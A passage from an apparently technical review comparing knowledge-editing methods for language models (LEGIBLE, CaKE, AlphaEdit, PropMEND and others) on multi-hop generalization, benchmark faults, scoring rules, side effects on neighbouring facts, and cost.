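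Shi found no way to correct these poor bridges all at once. Shi fitted a linear map from bridge states to reading states on half of the authors, but it gave no improvement on the other half. Rewriting 120 facts with LEGIBLE barely changed accuracy on other facts of the same relation (54% to 56%).

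## How far do the edits carry over to unseen multi-hop questions and paraphrases?

An edited model can get most of its MQuAKE score by repeating the edit's new object. In Shi's test on Qwen2.5, that object is the answer to 241 of the 300 two-hop cases. Plain LoRA scores 71%. A model would get the same score by answering 81% of those 241 cases correctly and only 30% of the other 59.

AlphaEdit has the opposite profile. It answers only 19% of the 300 cases correctly, the lowest score in the comparison, because it rarely works when the edit changes the second hop. But when the edit changes the first hop, only models trained with LEGIBLE's loss do better. Choosing a method by its average score would therefore rule out one of the better ones for questions like the one about Eddie Mathews's capital.

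### Accuracy when only the first hop changes

Shi's main comparison uses 213 two-hop questions in which the first hop is edited. The corrected 3,000-case sample seems to contain 240 such questions, and Shi used 27 of them to develop LEGIBLE, so the 213 are probably all the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Shi's 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
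|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 (48–61) | 51 (44–57) | 52 (45–58) | 61 |
| Plain LoRA with paraphrases | 30 (24–36) | 30 (24–36) | 30 (23–36) | 38 |
| CaKE | 27 (22–33) | 34 (28–41) | 31 (24–37) | 42 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | – |
| CaKE with LEGIBLE's loss | 64 (57–70) | 63 (57–69) | 57 (50–63) | – |
| LEGIBLE | 71 (65–77) | 62 (56–69) | 63 (56–69) | 78 |

CaKE's practice questions make no detectable difference in the three smaller models. The intervals are wide enough to allow an effect of a few points, but not one close to the size of LEGIBLE's. Shi gives no intervals for AlphaEdit or the 14B model. A simple estimate for 213 questions gives an interval of about 7 points either side, which would still leave AlphaEdit clearly below LEGIBLE. AlphaEdit scores 12 to 26 points higher than CaKE, although it uses no practice questions and changes only a few early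 layers.

Shi also looked at just the chains that the unedited model had combined correctly with its original facts. The three smaller models still answered 68% to 81% of these correctly after an edit with LEGIBLE, compared with 60% to 66% after AlphaEdit and 32% to 38% after CaKE. Most of CaKE's failures therefore can't come from a general inability to answer that kind of question.

The problem seems smaller in the larger model, but it remains. From 7B to 14B, accuracy rises by 15 points with CaKE and by 8 with plain LoRA, while the unedited model improves by 7. CaKE's gain is larger than chance would usually produce. Shi concludes that scale doesn't solve the problem for the older methods, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that.

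The comparison leaves out MCircKE, IFMET and ACE, so it can't show whether a circuit map or deeper MLP edits would help with these questions.

### Why CaKE's lead is so much smaller here

Yao and colleagues reported that CaKE led LoRA by 30 points or more with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Shi's tests, CaKE led plain LoRA by only 4 to 7 points across all two-hop cases, and Shi attributes that lead entirely to questions whose answer is in CaKE's training text. The two experiments differ in several ways, and neither paper tests those differences separately, so any explanation of the gap between their results is an inference.

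The main reason is probably the weak LoRA baseline in the CaKE paper. On the corrected sample, the baseline's single-fact accuracy was only 65% with Llama-3 and 37% with Qwen2.5. Shi's models, which were trained on six paraphrases of each edit, recalled at least 97% of the new facts.

Weak recall matters more on MQuAKE than those figures suggest, because many cases contain more than one edit. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that in the original 3,000-case sample, 1,093 cases have one edit, 1,067 have two, 572 have three and 268 have four, an average of two per case. If errors were independent, a model that gets each fact right 65% of the time would get both facts right in only 42% of two-edit cases.

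The number of hops may also explain some of the gap. Yao and colleagues averaged over chains of two, three and four facts, and CaKE's advantage was especially large on four-fact chains. Shi's main comparison contains only two-hop questions, so any benefit of CaKE's practice on longer chains would not show up there. Testing for that benefit would require a baseline that has properly learned the edits.

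Scoring is the least likely explanation, because both papers use lenient rules and each applies the same rule to CaKE and LoRA.

Yao and colleagues also found that CaKE improved accuracy wherever the edit fell in the chain, which seems to conflict with Shi's result. But they compared CaKE with methods that either stored the edits poorly or changed only a few layers, so it could beat all of them on first-hop edits and still do no better than a well-trained LoRA.

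### The same pattern in RippleEdits

Shi repeated the comparison on RippleEdits, using 273 edits to facts about popular entities. The edited fact is the first hop in compositionality I questions and the last hop in compositionality II questions. Shi kept a test only if the unedited model knew its underlying facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | I: Qwen2.5 | I: Llama-3 | I: Qwen3 | II: Qwen2.5 | II: Llama-3 | II: Qwen3 |
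|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 30 | 26 | 28 | 76 | 80 | 79 |
| CaKE | 31 | 29 | 29 | 96 | 80 | 100 |
| CaKE with LEGIBLE's loss | 57 | 46 | 53 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| LEGIBLE | 63 | 49 | 56 | 92 | 95 | 76 |
| Number of questions | 572 | 644 | 573 | 25 | 40 | 33 |

On compositionality I, plain LoRA and CaKE score close to their results on MQuAKE. This helps confirm the MQuAKE results because the questions come from a different benchmark. Each edit has at least two questions on average, so LEGIBLE's lead doesn't depend on one convenient question about each new fact.

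CaKE's practice seems to help with compositionality II. With Qwen3, CaKE gets all 33 questions right, compared with about 26 for plain LoRA and 25 for LEGIBLE. In one of its practice tasks, the model has to give the new object from an indirect description of the subject, which is close to what these questions require. But 33 questions is a small sample, and CaKE shows no such advantage with Llama-3.

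### Facts about invented people

Edits to real people compete with an old fact. Balesni and colleagues' semi-synthetic benchmark avoids this by connecting invented people to real entities. For example, a model might learn where an invented person works and then have to say which city that workplace is in. Shi wrote the facts in 18 sets of 20, with one LoRA per set, and asked 1,380 two-hop questions. The models recalled every new fact when asked directly.

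| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| Plain LoRA | 17% | 11% |
| Better of the two lens losses | 22% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Question names the real entity | 67% | 66% |

The last row is a practical ceiling because it shows how often the model can answer the second hop on its own. Shi says that LEGIBLE recovers about three quarters of this ability in Llama-3 and that plain fine-tuning recovers a quarter. But the untrained model already gets 8% of the answers right by guessing. If we subtract those guesses, LEGIBLE closes about 69% of the gap in Llama-3 and 56% in Qwen2.5, while plain LoRA closes 15% and 4%.

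These results extend LEGIBLE's advantage to 20 facts at a time. They also show that an old fact can't be the only obstacle for plain LoRA, because the model has no old workplace to recall for an invented person.

### A method that learns how to spread edits

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, independently found the same contrast with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They divided the RippleEdits questions that test an edit's consequences by whether the answer appears word for word in the edit. It does in 1,373 of 2,959 cases, or 46%.

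| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT, better of two versions | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% when the model can copy the answer from the edit, but lowers it slightly when it can't. Editing only partly explains the low scores in the last column. Liu and colleagues point out that many questions concern obscure entities, and a model that doesn't know the second fact can't answer even if it has learned the first.

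PropMEND takes a different approach from the other methods because it learns how to edit. It builds on MEND, an older method that uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to adjust the changes to the model. Training the hypernetwork involves three steps:

1. The model reads a new fact as ordinary text, which gives a gradient, the direction in which plain fine-tuning would change the weights.
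2. The hypernetwork transforms this gradient, and the result changes the model.
3. The changed model answers questions that depend on the new fact. Its errors train the hypernetwork to produce better changes next time.

The loss for the third step is

L = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, W̃)

Here W̃ is the model's weights after the edit, and the qᵢ are P questions with answers aᵢ. A second term discourages changes to unrelated answers. MEND trains its hypernetwork on paraphrases of the edit instead of questions about the edit's consequences. After training, PropMEND needs only the text of a new fact and no practice questions about it.

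The hypernetwork may have learned a narrower skill than its designers wanted. To check, Liu and colleagues built Controlled RippleEdit, in which each case is a short story about an invented person or company and three real entities. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The test questions include questions about the currency of the country where he was born and the capital of the country where he spent most of his adult life.

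The dataset draws on 189 real entities and 38 relations largely covered by the knowledge of the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Liu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 4,000 stories and tested it with familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Best competing edit | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 11.2% |
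| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

PropMEND is the most accurate editing method in every column, but it loses about half of its accuracy when either the entities or the relations are new, and nearly three quarters when both are. The questions in the last column are also somewhat harder, since accuracy with the fact in the prompt falls by 11 points, but that is too little to explain PropMEND's 46-point drop.

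The scaled-up version, with a larger hypernetwork and 30,000 training stories, answered almost every familiar question correctly, but the extra training made no difference when both the entities and the relations were new. A near-perfect score on familiar relations is weak evidence that a model can use a new fact in general. The 89% that Gao and colleagues reported on MQuAKE-CF may be weak evidence for the same reason, since their practice questions may overlap with the test.

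Shi also tested LEGIBLE on Controlled RippleEdit, using Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy rose from 8% to 34% on the familiar split and from 4% to 21% on the unfamiliar one, though Shi doesn't say whether the starting figures are for the unedited model or plain fine-tuning. Judging by the question-by-question results, the unfamiliar split had only about 90 questions. LEGIBLE has no hypernetwork, so neither split was familiar to it in the way the first split was to PropMEND. The two methods were also tested with different model sizes and scoring methods, so the results don't show which generalizes better.

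### Second hops that training never covered

CaKE, plain LoRA and LEGIBLE make an edit without information on what a later question will ask about the bridge entity. MCircKE's published tests, however, use the question's own second relation to map the circuit.

Shi tested new second relations more directly in the experiment that used either LEGIBLE or plain LoRA to rewrite Qwen2.5's original first-hop facts one at a time. Shi kept the same bridge but asked about it through a relation that appeared nowhere in training. Shi described the bridge both in a wording used in LEGIBLE's training and in a new form, "the … associated with" the subject.

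| How the question describes the bridge | Before rewriting | Plain LoRA | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a wording LEGIBLE trained on | 67% | 51% | 88% |
| In a new wording | 75% | 57% | 89% |

Each row covers 203 questions for which the model knew both facts separately. LEGIBLE does about equally well in both rows, so its gain doesn't seem to depend on the trained description. In the new wording, it fixed 37 of the 50 questions the model had failed before. Plain LoRA fixed about 9 and made the model worse overall, even though its edits only repeated facts the model already knew.

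A shortcut from the subject to the answer could inflate these scores. To look for one, Shi replaced each subject with another that led to a different bridge. The unedited model still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the questions. Without those questions, LEGIBLE's improvement was almost the same, from 74% to 88%.

The gain was smaller when Shi wrote all 213 facts into one LoRA. Accuracy on the new relations rose from 75% to 81%, while plain LoRA lowered it to 62%. This setup is closer to practical use, since people usually need to change more than one fact.

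Rewriting a true fact is easier than replacing it, because the new training agrees with what the model has already stored. The result is good evidence that LEGIBLE can improve access to a fact for many later questions at once. Compositionality I in RippleEdits is better evidence of how LEGIBLE handles facts that change, and its scores there are lower, at 49% to 63%.

### New wordings

A paraphrase can reword the edited fact or a multi-hop question that depends on it, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other. PropMEND trains a hypernetwork on questions about an edit's consequences. When Liu and colleagues trained a version on paraphrases of the edit instead, accuracy on familiar multi-hop questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, only slightly above the unedited model's 8.0%.

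Yao and colleagues report no separate paraphrase test for CaKE. Their training data includes paraphrases, and CaKE does well on single facts, but neither shows how often a CaKE model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. Multi-hop scores don't show this either, for CaKE or for other methods scored under MQuAKE's usual rule, because that rule counts a question as correct if the model answers any one of its wordings correctly.

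Shi checked whether LEGIBLE's training descriptions had simply prepared the model for the exact phrases in the test. Depending on the model, 53 to 65 of the 213 questions contain one of these descriptions word for word. The table gives LEGIBLE's accuracy on questions with and without this overlap.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question contains a trained description | 75% | 63% | 62% |
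| Question contains none | 69% | 62% | 64% |

LEGIBLE performs as well, or nearly as well, when the phrase is new. The questions without overlap include forms that its descriptions never use, such as "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". This result is strong evidence that LEGIBLE changes more than the model's response to a few fixed phrases.

On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE gets 63% of the fill-in-the-blank versions and 48% of the question versions right. It gets at least one of the two right for 71% of the questions, but that doesn't show that the model answers consistently, since these figures imply that it gets both right for only about 40% (63 + 48 − 71 = 40).

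For the unedited model, the same calculation gives 37% correct in both versions, based on 51% and 40% for the individual versions and 54% for at least one. LEGIBLE scores 17 points higher than the unedited model when one correct version is enough, but only about 3 points higher when both must be correct. Shi's claim that edited facts combine more often than the model's original ones therefore depends heavily on the lenient rule. The comparison between LEGIBLE and CaKE is safer, because CaKE answers only 27% of the questions correctly in at least one version. Its score when both must be correct can't exceed that, which is well below LEGIBLE's 40%.

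### Answers that appear in the training text

Paraphrases can give away the answer to a first-hop-edit question, which the edit itself should never mention. For example, one paraphrase in MQuAKE asks "which Asian country" someone comes from, and the multi-hop question asks for the continent. Shi found the answer in plain LoRA's training text for 31 of the 213 questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
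|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, without the 31 questions | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Plain LoRA, without the 31 questions | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| LEGIBLE, without the 31 questions | 66% | 57% | 57% |

These 31 questions account for a large part of plain LoRA's score. On Qwen2.5, its 30% amounts to about 64 correct answers. Without these questions, about 38 remain, so the model must have got around 26 of the 31 right. Its accuracy on questions with no such clue is about one in five.

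LEGIBLE also loses about 5 points on each model, because it trains on the same sentences. Its lead over plain LoRA hardly changes, but its lead over the model's original knowledge shrinks to 13 points on Qwen2.5 and 7 on the other two. A real update can keep these clues, since they can help a user get the right answer, but they make the benchmark a worse test of whether the model has combined two facts.

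### How strict the scoring is

Under the usual scoring rule, an output is correct if it contains the right answer, or another name for it, anywhere. A model can therefore name the old capital first and the new one second and still get credit. Shi also applied a stricter rule, which requires the right answer in the first clause and doesn't allow the output to name the bridge entity or the old answer.

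| | Qwen2.5: usual | Qwen2.5: strict | Llama-3: usual | Llama-3: strict | Qwen3: usual | Qwen3: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 35% | 51% | 30% | 52% | 37% |
| Plain LoRA | 30% | 15% | 30% | 11% | 30% | 21% |
| CaKE | 27% | 14% | 34% | 18% | 31% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 50% | 62% | 45% | 63% | 53% |

All scores fall, but LEGIBLE stays far ahead of the other methods. Plain LoRA and CaKE lose about half their correct answers on Qwen2.5. Many of their apparent successes must therefore include an extra answer that the strict rule rejects, or give the correct answer only after the first clause.

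The strict rule penalizes the unedited model more than the trained models because, as Shi notes, the unedited model often writes out its reasoning while the trained models give short answers. If the unedited model writes that Mathews was American and then answers Washington D.C., the strict rule counts this as wrong because the output mentions the bridge. This is a sensible way to exclude written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model would have failed without writing out its reasoning.

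Shi's rewriting test suggests that the difference in style matters. Each prompt in that test began with four examples of short, direct answers, and another language model judged the output. The unedited Qwen2.5 got 54% of the original chains right, compared with 35% under the strict rule, even though the judge rejected answers that named the bridge first. LEGIBLE's 15-point lead under the strict rule therefore probably overstates its advantage over the model's own knowledge.

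Automatic matching can also mark wrong responses as correct. According to Liu and colleagues, the exact-match rule they took from RippleEdits searches for the answer in the question and the model's output combined, so any response counts as correct if the question contains a correct answer. Their main results use GPT-4o-mini as a judge instead, which avoids that problem but makes the scores depend on another model's decisions.

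### Faults in MQuAKE

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that built MQuAKE, documents the benchmark's errors in detail. It reports that errors affect up to 33% of the questions and answers in one dataset and setting, and 76% in another, but most of these appear only when researchers apply many edits at once.

Suppose one case changes Kamal Haasan's citizenship to the United States, and another asks a question that depends on his original citizenship. After the first edit, the benchmark will mark a correctly edited model's answer to the second question as wrong. Applying the edits from 100 randomly chosen cases makes the expected answer wrong for 2,013 of the other cases in the original 3,000-case sample, and for 1,421 of 1,868 in MQuAKE-T. Edited cases can also conflict with each other, which gives 998 cases a wrong expected answer when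 all 3,000 are applied at once.

These conflicts don't arise when each test applies only one case to the original model. Shi tests on MQuAKE this way and says CaKE does too. Zhang and colleagues also edit one case at a time in IFMET's main tests. The 33% and 76% therefore don't apply to those results. They could matter for the tests by Gao and colleagues, who trained one LoRA on many edits, if their filtered sample still contained conflicting cases.

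Other faults remain even with one case at a time:

| Fault in the original 3,000-case sample | Cases | Fixed in the corrected sample? |
|---|---|---|
| All three wordings leave out part of the chain | 672 | No |
| Exact duplicates | 4 | No |
| Edits that give the same fact different new objects | 3 | Yes |

Missing information is the serious problem, since it affects 22% of the original sample. In one case, the chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three questions are about Mohler's own religion. If an edit changes his employer, the benchmark's correct answer becomes the new employer's religion, but a correct reading of the questions gives a model no reason to answer that way.

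This fault probably lowers the scores of edited models more than those of unedited ones. Before the edit, Mohler and his employer may well have the same religion, so the unedited model can be right by accident, which is much less likely after the edit. Shi doesn't report removing such questions from the 213, so edited models may compare somewhat better with the unedited model than the scores suggest. The fault should affect comparisons between editing methods less, because they are all tested on the same incomplete questions.

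Zhong, Lu and colleagues repaired the questions and tested two methods that look up edits in a separate memory. With 1,000 cases edited, their own method scored 36% on the original sample, 41% on the corrected one and 57% on the repaired one. The older method MeLLo scored between 14% and 15% on all three. Repairing the questions roughly doubled the gap between the methods, from about 22 points to 43. That setting includes conflicts between cases, so the size of the change doesn't carry over to Shi's tests, but the change is a good reason to repeat the comparison between CaKE, AlphaEdit and LEGIBLE on repaired questions.

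## What do the edits damage, and what do they cost?

Fine-tuning a model on one fact can change its answers to questions about other facts. How much damage researchers find depends on what they test. Yao et al. and Zhao et al. found almost no damage on general benchmarks, while Shi found a lot when testing facts that resemble the edited one.

### What general benchmarks show

Yao and colleagues tested models before and after editing them, using MMLU, GSM8k, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the scores in percent.

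| Model | CommonsenseQA | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 76.1 | 67.9 | 63.8 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, CaKE | 75.1 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 73.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 82.3 | 33.4 | 71.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE | 82.6 | 37.4 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 72.6 | 34.2 | 63.4 | 72.2 |

CaKE never lowers a benchmark score by more than one point. The benchmarks can detect damage, since ROME lowers Qwen2.5's scores on three of them by 8 to 10 points. But Yao and colleagues don't state the number of edits alongside the scores, and one edit should do much less harm than hundreds.

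Zhao and colleagues report even smaller changes. MMLU scores changed by 0.10 points and CommonsenseQA scores by 0.24 after MCircKE, compared with 0.34 and 1.24 after plain LoRA. They don't say whether the scores rose or fell, and they don't name the model. If it was one of the GPT-2 models, the MMLU result means little, because models that small do little better than guessing on MMLU, so their scores have almost no room to fall.

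### Facts about other subjects

Shi's locality test covers unrelated facts and neighbouring facts, which share the edit's relation but not its subject. After the edit to Eddie Mathews's citizenship, for example, the model should still give Russia as Fyodor Dostoyevsky's country. The table includes only facts that the model knew before the edit, and shows how many it still gets right.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: neighbours | Qwen2.5-7B: unrelated | Llama-3-8B: neighbours | Llama-3-8B: unrelated | Qwen3-8B: neighbours | Qwen3-8B: unrelated |
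|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 42% | 83% | 26% | 65% | 33% | 75% |
| CaKE | 39% | 82% | 25% | 71% | 31% | 75% |
| CaKE with LEGIBLE's loss | 63% | 90% | 45% | 81% | 56% | 87% |
| LEGIBLE | 66% | 92% | 46% | 79% | 62% | 92% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 92% |

After a CaKE edit, Qwen2.5 gets about six in ten of the neighbouring facts wrong. This may be because a prompt such as "Fyodor Dostoyevsky is a citizen of" differs from the training sentence only in the name. The training text never gives anyone else a different country, so the model can reduce its loss by making "the United Kingdom" more likely after any sentence of this kind. The practice questions seem a less likely cause, because plain LoRA does about as badly without them.

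In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, CaKE preserves 30% of neighbouring facts and LEGIBLE 56%, both lower than in the 7B model.

The same test casts doubt on another of Shi's comparisons. LRSD, which trains the subject's middle layers to resemble its later ones, scored only 11% on first-hop-edit questions in Llama-3, but it also left the model with 7% of its unrelated facts. A model that damaged would fail two-hop questions whether or not LRSD's idea was sound.

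### Why the benchmarks miss this

General benchmarks rarely test facts of the kind that the edit changed. MMLU and CommonsenseQA also give the model a list of possible answers, so an edit that makes "the United Kingdom" too likely does no harm on a question whose options are four chemical elements. And a benchmark score is an average over all questions, so new correct answers can offset new mistakes, whereas Shi's test counts only the new mistakes.

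*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) tested other editing methods with up to 2,048 simultaneous edits. Scores on most general tasks again stayed very close to those of the unedited model, while accuracy on the editing tests generally fell as the number of edits grew.

Qwen2.5 loses 18% of its unrelated facts after CaKE, but its MMLU score doesn't change, which is harder to explain. This may be partly because Shi's questions require the model to write its own answer within 10 tokens, so an edit that changes how the model phrases its answers can look like a loss of knowledge.

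Shi's experiment with rewriting true facts gives some support for this. It used sample answers in the prompt and a language model as judge. Plain LoRA lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 89% to 77% and on unrelated facts from 75% to 69%, while LEGIBLE lowered it only to 86% and 73%. These losses are much smaller than in the main test, but rewriting a true fact may do less harm than replacing it with a false one, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompts and scoring.

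### Using a new fact without spreading it

AlphaEdit's change usually takes effect only where the text names the subject, which protects neighbouring facts. A question about Dostoyevsky doesn't contain "Eddie Mathews", so the edit doesn't change the answer. This is also why AlphaEdit fails when the edited fact comes last.

LEGIBLE trains the model's representation of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews". Most of those words also appear in descriptions of other people, so the training can change the representations of those descriptions too. The neighbour term in the loss counteracts this by keeping the representations of descriptions of a few other subjects as they were. The table shows the term's effect in an early version of LEGIBLE, which used handwritten descriptions.

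| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: neighbours | Qwen2.5-7B: unrelated | Llama-3-8B: neighbours | Llama-3-8B: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaKE | 39% | 82% | 25% | 71% |
| LEGIBLE without the neighbour term | 32% | 78% | 8% | 53% |
| LEGIBLE with the neighbour term | 47% | 86% | 30% | 73% |

Without the term that preserves facts about other subjects, LEGIBLE does more damage than CaKE. In Llama-3, it leaves only 8% of neighbouring facts intact. The part of the loss that makes an edit usable in two-hop questions therefore also makes the edit spread to other subjects, unless something prevents it.

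The standard version holds three other subjects in place for each edit. Shi tried larger numbers with Qwen2.5 on 100 development cases:

| Other subjects per edit | Neighbours kept | Unrelated facts kept | First-hop-edit questions correct | All multi-hop cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 88% | 56% | 77% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% | 67% | 75% |
| 20 | 77% | 90% | 63% | 72% |
| 30 | 80% | 91% | 59% | 71% |

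Shi concludes that extra subjects protect more neighbours without making the new fact harder to combine with other facts. The results are consistent with this, but only 27 questions had an edited first hop, so the difference between 56% and 67% is three answers. Accuracy over all the cases falls by 6 points, perhaps because the model becomes less likely to repeat the new object. Ten subjects still look like a better choice than three, since they save 12 points on neighbouring facts and lose 2 points overall.

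Shi ranks LEGIBLE above AlphaEdit by averaging four scores: accuracy on all two-hop cases, accuracy on first-hop-edit questions, and the shares of neighbouring and unrelated facts kept. On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE averages 78% and AlphaEdit 67%. But equal weights are hard to justify, because people are likely to ask about only a few consequences of Mathews's citizenship, while the edit could disturb the model's answers about the citizenship of thousands of other people. For someone who mainly wants the rest of the model to stay the same, LEGIBLE's loss of a third of the neighbouring facts could easily outweigh its 18-point lead on first-hop-edit questions. However, AlphaEdit is a poor choice if users will often describe the subject of the edited fact instead of naming it.

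### Many edits at once

Most of these results come from models given only one edit, or the one to four edits in a single MQuAKE case. Real updates would usually involve many more edits.

| Study | Edits in the model when tested |
|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, CaKE | One MQuAKE case at a time, according to Shi |
| Zhao and colleagues, MCircKE | Single edits |
| Shi, LEGIBLE | Usually one case; also 20 invented facts or 213 true ones |
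| Gao and colleagues, practice questions with stories | All edits in a dataset, together or in successive batches |

When Shi wrote 20 facts about invented people into one LoRA, LEGIBLE still scored far higher than plain LoRA on two-hop questions. Shi reports no neighbour test for these models, so it is unclear whether the damage grows with the number of facts.

When Shi rewrote 213 true facts together instead of one at a time, LEGIBLE lost more than half of its gain on questions with new second relations, even though restating true facts should be easier than replacing them.

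Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about CaKE in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. They made 90 edits at once, nearly the maximum of 96 that MQuAKE-T allows without overlap, then ran the same four general benchmarks as CaKE's designers.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8k | BIG-Bench Hard | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 65.2 | 75.1 | 47.0 | 75.4 |
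| Llama-3.1-8B, CaKE | 63.0 | 63.2 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 65.0 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 72.0 | 83.6 | 54.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CaKE | 39.4 | 73.0 | 48.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 72.3 | 84.1 | 53.9 | 80.5 |

CaKE lowers every score, and Qwen2.5 loses 33 points on MMLU. General benchmarks can therefore miss the damage from a few edits but still show serious damage from 90 edits. The MMLU drop is odd because Qwen2.5 loses only 2 points on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. Perhaps the model stopped answering in the format MMLU requires, which would still be damage, but of a different kind from forgetting the material.

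The damage doesn't seem inevitable with LoRA. Li and colleagues also tested their own LoRA-based method, CODE, which trains the model on responses it gave when a story explained why the fact had changed. After 90 edits with CODE, Qwen2.5 still scored 71.7 on MMLU. They tuned CODE's learning rate for each model but don't mention doing the same for CaKE, whose usual settings may be too strong for 90 facts at once.

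Gao and colleagues tested neighbouring facts after teaching Qwen3-32B all the MQuAKE-CF edits together. The model answered 83.3% of the neighbour questions correctly after training on multi-hop questions, compared with 61.2% after training on single-hop questions and 52.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. AlphaEdit scored 76.1%. Multi-hop training made the edits most usable and also protected the neighbours best, so the two goals don't always conflict. It may protect neighbours because it includes many facts that the edits shouldn't change.

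In practice, new facts arrive over time. Gao and colleagues also edited in successive batches, testing both the latest edits and the earlier ones. There seems to be no published test of this kind for CaKE, MCircKE or LEGIBLE. Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether thousands of successive edits would interfere with each other in MCircKE, since different facts may depend on the same attention heads.

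### Time, data and computing power

CaKE needs another language model to write its practice questions. For the whole dataset of 3,000 cases, Yao and colleagues used about 10 million tokens, which cost about 20 dollars. That is roughly 3,300 tokens and less than a cent per case. The human work may be a larger burden, because each new type of fact needs its own question templates. Each edit then takes 40 to 60 training passes over the data. Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on two A800 GPUs.

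MCircKE needs a corrupted prompt from ChatGPT for each fact, then five backward passes to score the connections. Zhao and colleagues warn that this could be too slow for real-time edits to very large models, but training probably takes longer. Plain LoRA in Shi's setup trains on seven sentences in batches of four, so it needs two backward passes per round, or 80 over 40 rounds. Five more passes would add little, though mapping the circuit may need more memory. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long a full edit takes.

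LEGIBLE generates its own descriptions and targets, so it needs no outside language model. Someone has to find the right layer once for each new model. Shi reports that each edit then takes about 11 seconds on one 85 GB GPU when eight edits train together. Training them together saves time, but each edit has its own LoRA and doesn't affect the others, so this doesn't test whether one model can hold all eight.

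CODE took 569 seconds for a single edit to Qwen2.5-7B, but 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90, so joint editing matters for speed as well as for realism. Li and colleagues used an RTX 4090, a smaller GPU than the one used for LEGIBLE, so these times aren't directly comparable with LEGIBLE's.

Separate LoRAs also take up space. At rank 8 on every attention and MLP matrix, as in Shi's experiments, a LoRA for Llama-3-8B has about 21 million parameters, or 42 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Storing one for each of 3,000 cases would take 126 gigabytes, about eight times the size of the model. The system would also need a way to choose the right LoRA for each question. Merging the LoRAs into the model would avoid both problems, but their side effects could then add up.

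### Could one circuit serve many edits?

Zhao and colleagues suggest saving time by reusing circuits. To see how similar the circuits are, they mapped 200 MQuAKE cases in GPT-2 Large and compared all 19,900 pairs with the Jaccard coefficient:

J(A, B) = components in both circuits / components in at least one

If two circuits have 300 components each and share 150, they have 450 distinct components between them, so the coefficient is 150/450, or one third. The real circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same sizes. Zhao and colleagues propose storing a few typical circuits and using them as starting points for later edits, but they haven't tested an edit made this way.

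The overlap makes reuse plausible, but random sets are a weak baseline. All 200 circuits come from similar questions, so they may share components that handle the wording or help with almost any factual question. Swapping circuits between facts would test reuse directly, if the test also measured damage to neighbours.

Overlap could also make interference worse, because an edit to shared components may affect every fact that depends on them. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) reports that editing one reasoning pattern disturbed another more when their circuits were closer. If the same holds for single facts, the neighbours of an edited fact are especially at risk, since questions about two people's citizenship, for example, probably use much of the same circuit. Zhao and colleagues checked MCircKE's side effects only with MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which would probably miss this damage.

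## Are such edits needed when a model can reason in writing or look facts up?

The main tests of CaKE and LEGIBLE ask for a short answer, so the model has to combine the facts internally. A model that writes out its reasoning can find the capital of Eddie Mathews's country of citizenship in two steps, first writing "Eddie Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom", then completing "The capital of the United Kingdom is" with "London". Each step is a one-hop question, which edited models usually get right.

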